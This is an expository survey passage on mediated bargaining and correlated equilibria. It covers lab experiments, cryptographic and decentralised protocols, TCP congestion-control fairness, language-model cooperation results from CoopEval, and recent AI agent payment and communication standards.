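Two players have to divide 100 units. Each is either strong or weak, and knows only its own strength. If they fail to agree, they fight, which destroys 30 units. A strong player gets all of the remaining 70 against a weak one, and two players of equal strength get 35 each.

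Suppose half of all players are strong. A strong player who doesn't know its opponent's strength expects 52.5 from fighting, so it rejects an even split. The players could tell each other how strong they are, but a weak player could get 70 from another weak player by pretending to be strong. A mediator can do better by collecting the players' reports of their strength in confidence and following a published program.

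| Reports | What the mediator does |
|---|---|
| Both weak | Recommends 50 each |
| One strong, one weak | Recommends 70 for the strong player and 30 for the weak one with probability 5/8, and otherwise 50 each |
| Both strong | Recommends 50 each half the time, and otherwise walks out, so that they fight |

The mediator walks out on some pairs of strong players to deter weak players from claiming to be strong. A weak player who lies this way raises its average from 50 to 62.5 against a weak opponent but lowers it from 37.5 to 25 against a strong one. The two effects cancel, so the weak player gains nothing by lying.

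Offering some unequal pairs an even split makes claiming to be strong less profitable, so the mediator can walk out less often. This works only because a strong player offered 50 can't tell whether its opponent is strong or weak. The odds are four to three that the opponent is strong, so fighting is worth 4/7 × 35 + 3/7 × 70 = 50 on average, and the player has no reason to refuse.

If everyone is honest and follows the mediator's recommendations, 87.5 percent of meetings end in peace, which is more than any equilibrium of direct talks can achieve. A mediator whose recommendations revealed the opponent's strength could achieve peace in at most 80 percent of meetings. When only a third of the players are strong, hiding the opponent's strength no longer helps. The best program then ends mediation for every strong pair and for a quarter of the unequal pairs, and 78 percent of meetings end in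 peace.

The advantage also depends on what the players are hiding. Casella and colleagues cite a very similar model by Fey and Ramsay, in which each player hides its own cost of fighting and a mediator does no better than direct talks. So the result may not carry over to negotiations in which each side hides only how much it wants a deal.

### More honesty, but no more peace

The experiment had 144 subjects, mostly students at Columbia University and Barnard College. In half the sessions, each player had an even chance of being strong, and in the other half the chance was one third. Every subject played 20 rounds of direct talks and 20 with a computer mediator, against changing, anonymous opponents. In direct talks, the subjects sent each other messages and then made demands. The computer ran the best program, which was displayed on a screen at the front of the room throughout. In a third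 treatment, a fellow subject mediated without a published program.

| | Direct talks | Human mediator | Computer mediator | Best equilibrium with the computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Half of players strong** | | | | |
| Weak players who admit it | 31% | 38% | 57% | 100% |
| Meetings that end in peace | 57% | 50% | 55% | 87.5% |
| **A third of players strong** | | | | |
| Weak players who admit it | 30% | 49% | 64% | 100% |
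| Meetings that end in peace | 49% | 40% | 46% | 78% |

Weak players were about twice as honest with the computer as with each other, as the theory predicts. But peace was no more common with the computer than with direct talks in either version.

When half of the players were strong, the extra fights had two main causes. Weak players who claimed to be strong made the computer walk out more often, and strong players who had reported honestly rejected more than a third of the even splits it recommended to them.

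If weak players lie even one time in ten, those rejections become rational. A strong player offered 50 is then slightly more likely to be facing a weak opponent, so fighting is worth about 50.3, more than the offer. Once some strong players reject even splits, the others have less reason to accept, because a split that goes through is then more likely to be with a weak opponent, whom they would rather fight. If all strong players reject even splits, the chance of peace falls from 87.5 to about 53 percent.

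Casella and colleagues prove that if players lie even rarely, there is no equilibrium in which honest strong players accept even splits. Complete honesty doesn't guarantee that they accept, because the game has another equilibrium in which everyone is honest and strong players still reject even splits.

When a third of the players were strong, much of the trouble came from strong players who lied. A strong player can claim to be weak, reject whatever the computer recommends and fight. It then gets 70 from a weak opponent and 35 from a strong one, the same as it would get by being honest, but the lie turns some agreements into fights.

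More than 90 percent of the subjects when strong, and 64 percent when weak, lost less than 5 percent of what they could have earned given how the others played, so they were not just confused. Under this program, mistakes that cost each player very little can cause a lot of conflict.

Casella and colleagues suggest changing the program so that players strictly prefer to obey. With half of the players strong, a designer could start from the program that achieves 80 percent peace. A strong player offered 50 under that program knows that its opponent also claimed to be strong, so it expects only about 35 from a fight and would still accept the offer if a few weak players lied. The program leaves 80 percent of strong pairs to fight, and at that rate weak players are indifferent between lying and honesty. Raising the rate to 85 percent would make honesty worth 1.25 units more to them than lying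 and reduce peace by only about one percentage point. Giving up some peace in theory seems worthwhile for a program that can survive mistakes.

Casella and colleagues describe an experiment by Blume, Lai and Lim in which a mediator garbled one player's messages to another, much like the pigeon in the section on recommended actions. Although the mediator's program was deliberately suboptimal, it made people more honest and moderately raised their payoffs.

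### Recommended moves in Chicken

In the game of Chicken, players have nothing to report, so an experimenter can study obedience separately from honesty. Cason and Sharma (2007), in *Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria*, gave subjects private recommendations drawn from a self-enforcing lottery. The subjects followed them about 80 percent of the time and earned much more than they would have in the equilibrium where each player chooses at random.

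To find out why the rest disobeyed, Cason and Sharma had people play against robots that always followed recommendations. People then obeyed more often, even when another person received the robot's earnings. Cason and Sharma conclude that people disobey each other because they doubt what the other will do, not because they care about the other player's payoff. Even slight doubt could matter under their lottery, because a player told to yield would get 21 on average from either yielding or daring, even if the other player was certain to obey.

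Duffy and Feltovich (2010), in *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, compared four lotteries in an experiment with 192 subjects. In their version of Chicken, each player gets 7 if both yield and nothing if both dare. If only one dares, that player gets 9 and the other gets 3. Each subject played 20 rounds with recommendations and 20 without. The "chance" column shows how often players would match the recommendations if they ignored them and played the random equilibrium.

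| Lottery | Self-enforcing? | Payoff if all obey | Obedience | Chance | Actual payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good: one third each for both yielding, only Player 1 daring and only Player 2 daring | Yes | 6.33 | 73% | 53% | 5.44 |
| Coin toss over who dares | Yes | 6.00 | 67% | 50% | 5.65 |
| Bad: both dare one time in five, otherwise one dares | Yes | 4.80 | 54% | 48% | 5.18 |
| "Very good": both yield four times in five, otherwise one dares | No | 6.80 | 60% | 58% | 5.35 |
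| No recommendations | | | | | 5.39 |

Subjects often disobeyed the recommendations. The "very good" lottery would have given them the most if everyone had obeyed, but a player told to yield could gain by daring. Players told to yield did so around 75 percent of the time at first, but this fell to little more than half. Subjects mostly ignored the bad lottery, although it is as self-enforcing as the good one.

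How often players obeyed explains much of the difference. In this game, daring is the better choice only if the other player dares less than 40 percent of the time. Under the good lottery, a player told to dare knew that the other had been told to yield, and players told to yield dared only 27 percent of the time, so obeying was the better choice. Under the bad lottery, a player told to dare faced an opponent who dared about 40.5 percent of the time, and so gained nothing by obeying. A recommendation that is self-enforcing when everybody obeys can stop being self-enforcing when only half do.

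The good lottery also shows how much disobedience can reduce payoffs. Although players followed its recommendations 73 percent of the time, both members of a pair did so in only 53 percent of cases. Payoffs were barely higher than those players earned without recommendations, and the payoff differences between the lotteries were not statistically significant.

### Unequal recommendations

Even when a mediator's lottery is fair, its outcome can give one player much less than the other. Anbarcı, Feltovich and Gürdal (2018), in *Payoff inequity reduces the effectiveness of correlated–equilibrium recommendations*, studied games in which two players each choose A or B. If they choose the same letter, both get nothing. If they choose different letters, the one who chose A gets the larger payoff. A fair coin toss determined which player should choose A.

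The game had six versions, with payoffs ranging from 10 and 7 to 13 and 1. Players told to choose A nearly always obeyed, while those told to choose B disobeyed more often when the gap between the payoffs was larger and when they had less to lose. Some gave up a small payoff so that both players would get nothing.

Anbarcı and colleagues explain this with a model of people who dislike getting less than others. Suppose the recommendation gives M to the favored player and n to the other, who dislikes each unit of difference as much as losing α units. For this second player, obeying is worth n − α(M − n) and disobeying is worth 0. The second player therefore obeys only if α is at most n/(M − n), which is 2.33 for payoffs of 10 and 7 but 0.08 for payoffs of 13 and 1.

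The same calculation shows which bargaining rules people might refuse to follow. Suppose the payoffs in the running example are dollars and a mediator recommends demands to two people. Anbarcı and colleagues cite Fehr and Schmidt's estimates that α is at most 0.5 for 60 percent of people, at most 1 for 90 percent and at most 4 for everyone.

| Rule | Recommended deal | Highest α at which Agent 2 obeys | Share of people who would obey as Agent 2 |
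|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | (4.5, 4.5) | No limit | Everyone |
| Nash | (6, 4) | 2 | At least 90% |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | (6.86, 3.43) | 1 | About 90% |
| Utilitarian | (12, 0) | 0 | Only people who don't mind falling behind |

These figures are rough, but the utilitarian rule clearly has a problem here that the other three mostly avoid.

This seems to conflict with Cason and Sharma's conclusion that social preferences don't explain disobedience. But in their game, a player told to yield might still get the same payoff as the other player, since both might have been told to yield, whereas a player told to choose B knows that obeying means getting less. Anbarcı and colleagues also mention an experiment by Kurz and colleagues in which biasing the lottery toward one player had little effect on obedience. People may tolerate a biased lottery more easily than a very unequal result.

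### Advice for whoever publishes a strategy

These experiments suggest that a standards committee should ask for more than a proof that a strategy is an equilibrium. The strategy should still be worth following if some rivals don't follow it, and every company should do better with the standard than without it. This is another reason to prefer the one-third lottery in the earlier game of Chicken.

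The committee should also be careful with strategies that depend on companies not knowing something. Dasgupta, Fiala and Mol (2024) tested a policy meant to make 2,600 online subjects better off as a group by revealing only part of the information. It did no better than telling them everything, because too few subjects followed its recommendations. Subjects followed them even less often when the group's interests conflicted with their own.

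Kuang, Weber and Dana (2006) found that players are less likely to follow advice on how to coordinate if the adviser stands to make money when they follow it, even in games where the players' own interests don't conflict. Players may therefore follow a strategy recommended by a neutral group of researchers, like the ones on Zlotkin and Rosenschein's imagined committee, but not the same strategy recommended by a large manufacturer.

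### Language models that write the mediator's program

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde and colleagues test language models that must choose a mediator before they can delegate to it. Each model first proposes a program for the mediator. The models then vote for all the proposals they approve of, and a random draw breaks any tie. Finally, each model decides whether to delegate to the winner or make its own move.

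The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. The instructions told each model to maximize its own points. They played the Prisoner's Dilemma and three other games:

- **Public goods:** Three players decide whether to pay into a pot that grows by half and is then shared equally.
- **Traveler's dilemma:** Two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5, and the one with the lower price earns more.
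- **Trust:** One player decides whether to invest with another, who decides whether to share the returns.

Tewolde and colleagues compared the mediator with several other arrangements. In repeated play, the models met the same partners again. With reputations, they met new partners but could see those partners' past moves. With contracts, they could agree on payments that depended on their moves. A score of 0 means that everyone defects, and 1 that everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which users gradually switch to the models that earn more.

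| Arrangement | All models equally common | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated play | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation: partners' own records | 0.32 | Not tested |
| Reputation: also the records of partners' past partners | 0.23 | Not tested |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without any arrangement, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost all the time. Li and Shirado (2025) and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) had found this behavior in reasoning models, but here the models without reasoning did the same.

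The mediator's average score was 0.83 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 0.81 in the trust game, but 0.67 in the traveler's dilemma and 0.47 in the public goods game, where three players have to delegate instead of two. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the trust game, 80 to 89 percent of the proposed programs made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate. The rate was about 22 percent lower in the other two games, mostly because of weak proposals from GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and GPT-5.2.

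One good proposal was often enough because the models could vote for it. In most games, at least one proposal won unanimous approval 70 to 90 percent of the time. But GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to the winning mediator. GPT-4o sometimes identified delegating as its best move but chose at random anyway to "stay unpredictable". GPT-4o's average score with a mediator was 0.24, while Claude and both versions of Gemini scored at least 0.85.

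This is evidence for choosing a mediator's program at run time. The better models cooperated even though no committee gave them a program or a strategy. However, the vote was easier than most bargaining. In all four games, the cooperative outcome gives every player the same payoff, so the models had little reason to disagree about which deal a program should aim for. In the game with the sacrifice option from the section on delegation, they would also have had to agree on how often Player 2 should sacrifice.

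Ng and Shen's market and the trading game in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* allow more conflict, but neither experiment shows whether models would keep to a published strategy when a rival demands more.

### Students, models and agents built to a standard

Unlike a student, an agent that runs a committee's strategy doesn't make careless mistakes, and its maker has time to check the committee's proof. If companies can also verify what their rivals' agents will do, they are in much the same position as Cason and Sharma's subjects when they played against obedient robots. Their results with robots are the best experimental support for publishing a strategy, and they suggest that a committee should put some effort into certifying agents.

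On the other hand, students passed up small gains that a company might take. In the mediation experiment with equal numbers of strong and weak players, strong subjects accepted almost 60 percent of even splits, although they would have earned slightly more by rejecting them. A company whose agent meets millions of opponents could profit from a tiny advantage in each meeting. Such companies might reach even fewer agreements than the students did under a program that leaves players indifferent.

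Language models are harder to classify because their makers train and instruct them but don't specify an answer to every offer. A company can therefore adopt the standard in good faith and still ship a model that departs from it. The models in CoopEval mostly justified their moves by citing their own payoffs and what would be an equilibrium. They almost never mentioned a dislike of inequality, so they may be less likely than people to reject unequal deals. But their instructions were to maximize their own points, and a model acting for a person who cares about fairness might behave differently.

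The models also didn't always respond to incentives as the theory predicts. When Tewolde and colleagues lowered the chance of another round in the Prisoner's Dilemma with reputations, the models tended to cooperate more, although a shorter expected game gives them less reason to. In repeated play, changing this chance made little difference, as Pal and colleagues (2026) also found. A proof that a strategy is an equilibrium may therefore predict poorly what such a model will do.

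All six models are well behind current ones, and newer models may compute their best moves more reliably. That would help a strategy that makes obeying clearly better than disobeying, but it could hurt one that works only because agents overlook small gains from disobeying. A committee can test this before publishing anything by having the models that companies plan to deploy play thousands of rounds against opponents that sometimes disobey.

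## Making a rule work with no central party

Even if companies test and certify their agents, somebody may still have to draw a lottery or collect reports when the agents meet. The third disagreement is whether a rule can work without such a party. A mediator is a central party, and many systems have none that everybody trusts. Abraham, Dolev and Halpern (2007), in *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators*, note that three companies can hire an auditing firm to mediate, but that groups on the internet change too quickly for that. Zlotkin and Rosenschein also include doing without a central decision maker among the five attributes by which they judge a protocol.

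A party can be central because it chooses the rule, runs it, or enforces the result. Different parties can do these jobs.

| | Who chooses the rule | Who runs it | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator that gives advice | Its designer | The mediator | Nobody, if the advice is self-enforcing |
| Delegation mediator | Its designer | The mediator | The mediator |
| Monotonic concession protocol | A committee | The agents | An authority that makes deals binding |
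| Internet congestion control | Engineers and standards bodies | The senders | Mostly nobody |

### Tossing a coin without a referee

Suppose the players in Chicken want to toss a coin to decide who dares, but neither trusts the other's coin. MacIver (2013), in *Collaborative coin flipping*, describes a solution in which each player tosses its own coin. Player 1 dares if the coins match, and Player 2 dares if they differ. Only one of the coins has to be fair, because a fair coin matches the other half the time, whatever the other shows. Game theorists call this a jointly controlled lottery.

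The players must show their coins at the same moment. If Player 1 announces its result first, Player 2 can claim whichever result wins. Sending more messages doesn't help. *Quantum And Relativistic Protocols For Secure Multi-Party Computation* (2009) explains that the player who sends the last message will choose the result it prefers. Everyone can predict that choice, so the message before it effectively becomes the last one. Repeating this argument back to the first message shows that one player can always win.

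One fix is to put the players so far apart that neither can hear the other's result before its own deadline. Another is for Player 1 to send its result in an encrypted form that it can't change later. Player 2 then announces its own result, and Player 1 sends the key. If Player 1 refuses to send the key, it loses the toss.

A coin can't replace the mediator's one-third lottery, though, because each player must learn only its own part of that plan. When two players talk directly, both hear everything, so neither part stays private. Gerardi and Myerson (2005), in *Sequential Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Communication*, report that two fully rational players who know each other's payoffs can reach only mixtures of Nash equilibria by talking. In Chicken, every such mixture has a lower total payoff than the one-third lottery.

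Direct talk can also be weaker than mediation when players have private information. According to *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?* (2026), a mediator can base what a player hears on what that player reported, which isn't possible in public talk. As a result, in some games players reveal useful information to a mediator but none in public talk.

### A mediator that only reads from a table

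*One-Shot Public Mediated Talk* (Lehrer and Sorin, 1997) shows that a mediator needs to do very little. In the paper's design, each player privately sends the mediator a number, and the mediator looks up the pair in a published table and announces the result to everyone. The mediator draws nothing at random and sends no private replies. The paper gives a table for the one-third lottery, shown here with different letters.

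| | Player 2 picks 1 | Player 2 picks 2 | Player 2 picks 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 picks 1** | A | A | C |
| **Player 1 picks 2** | A | B | B |
| **Player 1 picks 3** | C | B | C |

Each player picks a number at random. Player 1 then looks along its row and Player 2 looks down its column. A player yields if the announced letter appears there twice and dares if it appears once.

Suppose Player 1 picked 1 and hears "A". Player 2 must have picked 1 or 2. Player 2 will yield if it picked 1, because A appears twice in that column, and dare if it picked 2. Player 1 therefore knows exactly as much as it would if the original mediator had told it to yield. If Player 1 hears "C", Player 2 must have picked 3 and will yield, so Player 1 dares. Of the nine equally likely pairs of numbers, three lead both players to yield, three lead only Player 1 to dare, and three lead only Player 2 to dare.

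Lehrer and Sorin prove that such a machine can reproduce any self-enforcing lottery whose probabilities are fractions, and that a similar design works when players have private information to report. They compare it to an election, which also turns private votes into a public result. The machine is easier to trust than an ordinary mediator because the players can compare numbers after the game and check the announcement against the table, but it still has to keep the numbers secret until the players have moved.

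### Replacing the mediator with other players

With more players, the group can do without a mediator, because some players can handle a secret for others without learning it. *Unmediated Communication in Games with Complete and Incomplete Information* (Gerardi, 2000) gives a simple example with three possible plans, in which Player 3 should learn only its own move.

1. Player 1 secretly chooses two random ways of shuffling the plans, and Player 2 secretly chooses a number from 1 to 3. The plan they will use is the one that the first shuffle assigns to Player 2's number, so neither player knows it.
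2. Player 1 tells Player 2 the combined effect of the two shuffles, which doesn't reveal either one.
3. Player 2 applies the combined shuffle to its number and sends Player 3 the result, which is the plan in code.
4. Player 1 sends Player 3 a table that translates each code into a move for Player 3.

Player 3 now knows what to do. If two of the plans give it the same move, it can't tell which plan the others are following.

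Player 2 could spoil this by sending the wrong code. Gerardi's full scheme therefore has three players send every message to a fourth, who accepts the version most of them sent. With five or more players, the scheme can reproduce essentially any self-enforcing lottery.

Earlier schemes by Imre Bárány and Françoise Forges needed only four players but relied on threats. In Bárány's scheme, two players send each message. If the two versions differ, the talks stop and the others punish the cheat, even if punishing hurts them too. Rational players might not carry out such a threat. *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* (2023) proves that four players are enough without such threats.

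*Unmediated communication in games with (in)complete information* (Laclau, Vida and Azacis, 2024) covers the four-player case by a different method. The players run eleven conversations at once: a main one, six that each leave out messages between one pair of players, and four that each let one player stay silent. If somebody cheats in the main conversation, the players switch to one that the cheating couldn't have affected, so it changes nothing and they don't have to punish anyone.

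### How many players it takes

These results assume that players cheat alone. On the internet, one person can hold several identities, so a protocol also has to withstand players who cheat together. Some players may also have unknown goals, or run faulty software that makes them act as if they did. Abraham, Dolev, Gonen and Halpern began to study both problems together in 2006. They write k for the number of self-interested players who might collude and t for the number who might do anything.

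The table shows how many players are needed to replace a mediator if messages arrive on time. The last two columns give the smallest number that works when one player cheats out of self-interest, first with no faulty players and then with one.

| What the players can use | Players needed | k = 1, t = 0 | k = 1, t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private messages only | More than 3k + 3t | 4 | 7 |
| Also known payoffs and a punishment | More than 2k + 3t | 3 | 6 |
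| Private messages and public announcements | More than 2k + 2t | 3 | 5 |
| Cryptography | More than k + 3t | 2 | 5 |
| Cryptography and a trusted directory of keys | More than k + t | 2 | 3 |

In the last three rows, a player may still gain a tiny amount by cheating. Abraham and colleagues prove that the first four thresholds can't be lowered in general, although a smaller group is enough in some games.

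The punishment in the second row is something the other players can do that leaves everyone worse off than the planned outcome. Bargainers can usually punish by ending the talks. But this threat deters only agents who expect to gain from the deal, and Agent 2 doesn't under the utilitarian rule in the running example.

Three players who rely on the threat of punishment can't fix the number of rounds in advance. Abraham and colleagues show that the threat would stop working at some point before the end. An earlier three-player scheme by Elchanan Ben-Porath, which always ended within a fixed number of rounds, therefore can't work in general.

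Late messages make the task harder. Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2018), in *Implementing Mediators with Asynchronous Cheap Talk*, show that more than 4k + 4t players are enough when a message may take any length of time to arrive. That means five players if there is one self-interested cheat, and nine if there is also a faulty player. Geffner and Halpern (2021), in *Lower Bounds Implementing Mediators in Asynchronous Systems*, prove that this threshold can't be lowered in general either.

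Roughly, the players must be able to finish without hearing from k + t of them, because those players might be cheats who will never reply. But the silent players might be honest and slow, in which case all the cheats are among those who replied. The number of players who replied must therefore be more than three times the number of cheats, as in the first row of the table.

### What cryptography adds for two players

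Most bargaining involves only two sides, and there cryptography matters most. Dodis, Halevi and Rabin, in *A Cryptographic Solution to a Game Theoretic Problem*, give a method for players who can't break the encryption. It uses a kind of encryption that lets somebody add a number to a message without being able to read it. For the one-third lottery in Chicken, it works like this:

1. Player 1 lists the three pairs of moves, shuffles them, encrypts each move separately and sends the list to Player 2.
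2. Player 2 picks a pair at random. It disguises Player 1's encrypted move so that Player 1 can't tell which pair it came from, adds a secret number to its own encrypted move, and returns both.
3. Player 1 decrypts both. The first is Player 1's move. The second makes no sense to Player 1 because of the secret number, so Player 1 sends it back.
4. Player 2 subtracts the secret number and reads its own move.

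The players also prove to each other that they followed the instructions, without revealing anything else. If one player catches the other cheating, it chooses whatever strategy holds the cheater to the lowest payoff.

This threat is believable in Chicken because when the honest player dares, the cheat's best reply is to yield, which gives the honest player 7 and the cheat 2. Player 1 learns its move first and might want to quit after reading "yield", but it would then get only 2, compared with an average of 4 if it obeys.

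In other games, punishing a cheat can hurt the punisher. Hubáček, Nielsen and Rosen, in *Limits on the Power of Cryptographic Cheap Talk*, prove that in some two-player games no cryptographic protocol can replace the mediator without relying on empty threats. *Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols* contains a variant of the method that avoids empty threats for some lotteries.

Cryptography can also bring back a central party. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that players who need a trusted directory of keys are trusting whoever runs it instead of the mediator. They think people may still find the directory more trustworthy, which seems reasonable because it doesn't need to know anything about the negotiation.

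Conversation can replace only a mediator that gives advice. To replace a delegation mediator, the players need binding contracts or programs that can read each other. In every scheme above, the players must agree on the lottery before they start talking, so the schemes show how to run a rule without a central party but not how to choose one.

### Agents that run the protocol themselves

Mechanism design usually assumes a central planner, and Parkes and Shneidman point out in *Distributed Implementations of Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanisms* that the theory leaves all the computation to that planner. In the telephone auction from the section on fixing the rule in advance, the customer's telephone has this role. It collects the bids, and MCI wins and receives 20 cents, the amount AT&T bid.

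Suppose there is no such telephone, and AT&T's bid has to travel through MCI's network. MCI can drop the message. Sprint's 23 cents then appears to be the second-lowest bid, so MCI is paid that higher price. The auction gave MCI a good reason to bid honestly but not to pass on its rivals' bids.

Shneidman and Parkes (2004), in *Specification Faithfulness in Networks with Rational Nodes*, study protocols that avoid this problem. They give the example of computers that hold an election to choose the most powerful among them for a demanding task. The winner gets extra work, so the owner of a powerful computer may rewrite the software to lose. A designer has to make three kinds of behavior worthwhile:

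- reporting private information honestly,
- passing on other agents' messages unchanged, and
- doing the assigned calculations correctly.

Like Zlotkin and Rosenschein's committee, the designer publishes a suggested strategy along with the rules. Shneidman and Parkes call a protocol faithful if no agent gains by departing from this strategy in one or more of the three ways, as long as the others follow it and whatever private information they have. A designer can work towards faithfulness by having agents send messages along several routes, having several agents do the same calculation, and penalizing any mismatch. To make faithfulness easier to prove, the designer splits the protocol into phases and checks each one before the next begins.

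Engineers already have methods for coping with computers that behave arbitrarily, but these methods need a minimum number of computers that follow the protocol. Shneidman and Parkes want protocols that work even when every participant is self-interested. This is possible because self-interested cheating is more predictable than arbitrary failure. Their guarantee is narrower, though, because it doesn't cover agents that collude.

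Competition can sometimes replace a central party. *Distributed Multiagent Resource Allocation in Diminishing Marginal Return Domains* (Bachrach and Rosenschein, 2008) considers programs that need access to storage devices with different owners. Each additional program on a device adds less value than the one before. In every round, each program asks a randomly chosen owner what it would pay the program to use its device, and switches if the offer beats its current one. The programs settle into the arrangement with the largest total payoff, and the expected number of rounds grows only logarithmically with the number of programs.

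If owners face enough competition, neither they nor the programs can gain by deviating in a way that changes this arrangement. The participants also keep all the money, whereas a standard centralized auction may have to keep some of it to make honesty worthwhile. But two agents who can only deal with each other lack the competition that keeps participants honest.

### A bargaining rule built into the internet

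For decades, the internet has used a distributed rule to divide the capacity of its links. When senders put more data on a link than it can carry, the link delays or drops some of it. The senders' computers respond by slowing down, usually under the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP). McCullough, Raghavan and Snoeren call this a "distributed fairness calculation" in *The Role of End-to-End Congestion Control in Networks with Fairness-Enforcing Routers*.

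In this example, two links can each carry 12 megabits per second. One long connection uses both links, and each link also carries one short connection. If a connection's payoff is its rate, and its rate is zero without a deal, the rules from the first section divide the capacity as follows.

| Rule | Long connection | Each short connection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0 | 12 | 24 |
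| Nash | 4 | 8 | 20 |
| Egalitarian and Kalai-Smorodinsky | 6 | 6 | 18 |

Network engineers often aim for the rates with the largest sum of logarithms, which they call proportionally fair. This is the Nash rule. For rates x, y and z,

log x + log y + log z = log(xyz),

and a logarithm rises whenever the number inside it rises. The rates with the largest sum of logarithms therefore also have the largest product. With a disagreement point of zero, that is the product of the gains. In the example, the long connection gets x and each short one gets 12 − x, and x(12 − x)² is largest when x is 4.

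The senders can find these rates without knowing how many others there are. Suppose each link produces more congestion signals, such as dropped packets, as it fills up. Each sender raises its rate steadily and lowers it by a fixed amount for each signal. Its rate settles when the increases and decreases balance, which happens at the same number of signals per second for every sender. The long connection passes through two links, so each unit of its data triggers twice as many signals. It therefore settles at half the rate of the short ones, at 4 compared with 8.

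TCP's traditional algorithm, Reno, only comes close to this. It halves a sender's rate after a loss, so faster senders make larger cuts. If all the connections have the same delay, the long one gets about 5 and the short ones about 7 each, which is between what the Nash and egalitarian rules would give them.

The label also depends on what counts as a payoff. Extra speed matters less to a user who already has plenty, so one could define each user's payoff as the logarithm of its rate. The same division would then be the utilitarian one.

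### When some senders change the algorithm

TCP's recommended strategy isn't self-enforcing, because a sender that ignores congestion signals gets more capacity as long as the others respond to them. Shneidman and Parkes mention users who adjusted their TCP settings to get better service, which made service worse for others.

In 2016 Google introduced a different algorithm, BBR, which doesn't always slow down when packets are lost. Ware, Mukerjee and colleagues reported in 2019 that a single BBR connection could take about 40 percent of a link it shared with as many as 16 connections using older algorithms. An equal share among 17 connections would be about 6 percent. Google designed BBR to make better use of fast links, which shows that senders can upset a rule without intending to cheat.

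Mishra, Tiu and Leong found in 2022 that BBR's advantage shrinks as more senders use it. They predict a stable mixture of BBR and the older algorithm CUBIC, rather than a complete switch to BBR. The mixture would be a Nash equilibrium, because no sender would get a higher rate by switching algorithms, and it would divide capacity in a way that no committee chose.

Philip, Athapathu and colleagues measured competition between real internet services in *Prudentia* (2024). When two services shared a link, the losing one got 72 percent of its fair share on average, and one file-sharing service pushed some competitors down to 16 percent of theirs. Using the same algorithm everywhere wouldn't completely solve the problem. BINUS University's *The Math Proves It—Network Congestion Is Inevitable* reports a study that found many important algorithms can leave some users with almost nothing.

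Network operators can enforce fairness themselves. McCullough and colleagues describe routers that use "fair queuing", which gives each connection on a link an equal turn, so a greedy sender gains little. But if both links in the example did this, all three connections would get 6. The operators would have replaced the Nash rule with a different one, and the short connections would get a quarter less capacity than the Nash rule gives them.

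Giving connections equal turns also doesn't give people equal shares. A program that opens three connections gets three quarters of a link it shares with a program that opens one. Alizadeh, Balakrishnan and colleagues argue that a new approach is needed because senders increasingly disregard the old norm. They propose shares that don't depend on the sender's algorithm and that fit the commercial arrangements between networks. This would make the rule harder to evade, but existing contracts would influence the size of each share.

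### Repeated dealing and social norms

Agents who expect to meet again can enforce a rule themselves. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the section on delegation, a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 instead of 3. If the other player then defects forever, the first defector gets 1 in every later round. Cooperating is at least as good as defecting if the chance of another round is one half or more.

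When agents deal with each other repeatedly, the threat of later punishment can enforce a bargaining rule. But the same threat can support many different deals, so the agents need another way to choose the rule. They also need to recognize each other. Two companies that trade every week can, but connections that share an internet link for a few seconds usually can't. An AI agent that can easily return under a new name may also escape punishment.

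A social norm can extend enforcement to people who won't meet again, but somebody has to bear the burden of sustaining it. Tatur considers two people who are making something worth $1. Before it is finished, either could steal it and sell it for 60 cents. With an even split, the thief would gain 10 cents, so the norm has to impose guilt or sanctions equivalent to losing at least that much. With an 80/20 split, the penalty must be equivalent to at least 40 cents, because the person who expects 20 cents would gain 40 by stealing. An even split therefore needs the smallest penalty to sustain it.

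Other punishments make other rules easier to sustain. Suppose an agent can try to grab its best possible payoff, but the attempt has a fixed chance of ending the talks and leaving the agent with nothing. In the running example, that chance has to be at least 43 percent to protect the Kalai-Smorodinsky deal, 50 percent for the Nash deal and 62.5 percent for the egalitarian one. No chance below 100 percent protects the utilitarian deal, because Agent 2 gets nothing from it. Tatur shows that the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule is always the easiest to sustain with this punishment. A society with weak enforcement may therefore be unable to sustain the rule it prefers.

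### Standards for AI agents

Companies have recently published several standards that let AI agents communicate with and pay each other. They resemble the work of Zlotkin and Rosenschein's imagined committee, but they settle different questions.

Google released Agent2Agent (A2A) in April 2025 and later transferred it to the Linux Foundation. The protocol lets agents describe their skills, exchange messages and track the progress of a task. An agent can put an offer in a message, but A2A doesn't specify what an offer is, whose turn it is to make one or when the talks have failed.

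Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), from September 2025, lets a user give an agent permission to pay by signing a digital mandate. The mandate describes what the agent may buy, possibly with a price limit, and other signed records link the purchase to it. These records help enforce a deal after the agents have reached it. The mandate could also weaken the buyer's bargaining position, because a seller that can read the price limit has a reason to ask for the full amount.

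Two other standards let the seller set the price. Under the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and Stripe released in September 2025, the buyer's agent fills a cart and the merchant's system returns the total. Under x402, which Coinbase released in May 2025, a server responds to a request with a price, and the client must pay it to get what it requested.

None of these standards, as first published, specifies a bargaining rule or recommends a negotiating strategy. But letting one side set the price has much the same effect as choosing a rule. In the running example, Agent 1 can keep almost all of its 12 units if it can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, and Agent 2 can keep almost all of its 6 if it makes the offer instead.

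The effect is milder when valuations are private. In the earlier example of a buyer and a seller with valuations spread evenly between 0 and 1, a seller with cost c does best by asking for (1 + c)/2. The average gain from trade is then the same as with a fixed price of 1/2, but the seller gets two thirds of it instead of half. Competition between sellers can reduce this advantage, though not for a buyer who needs something that only one seller has.

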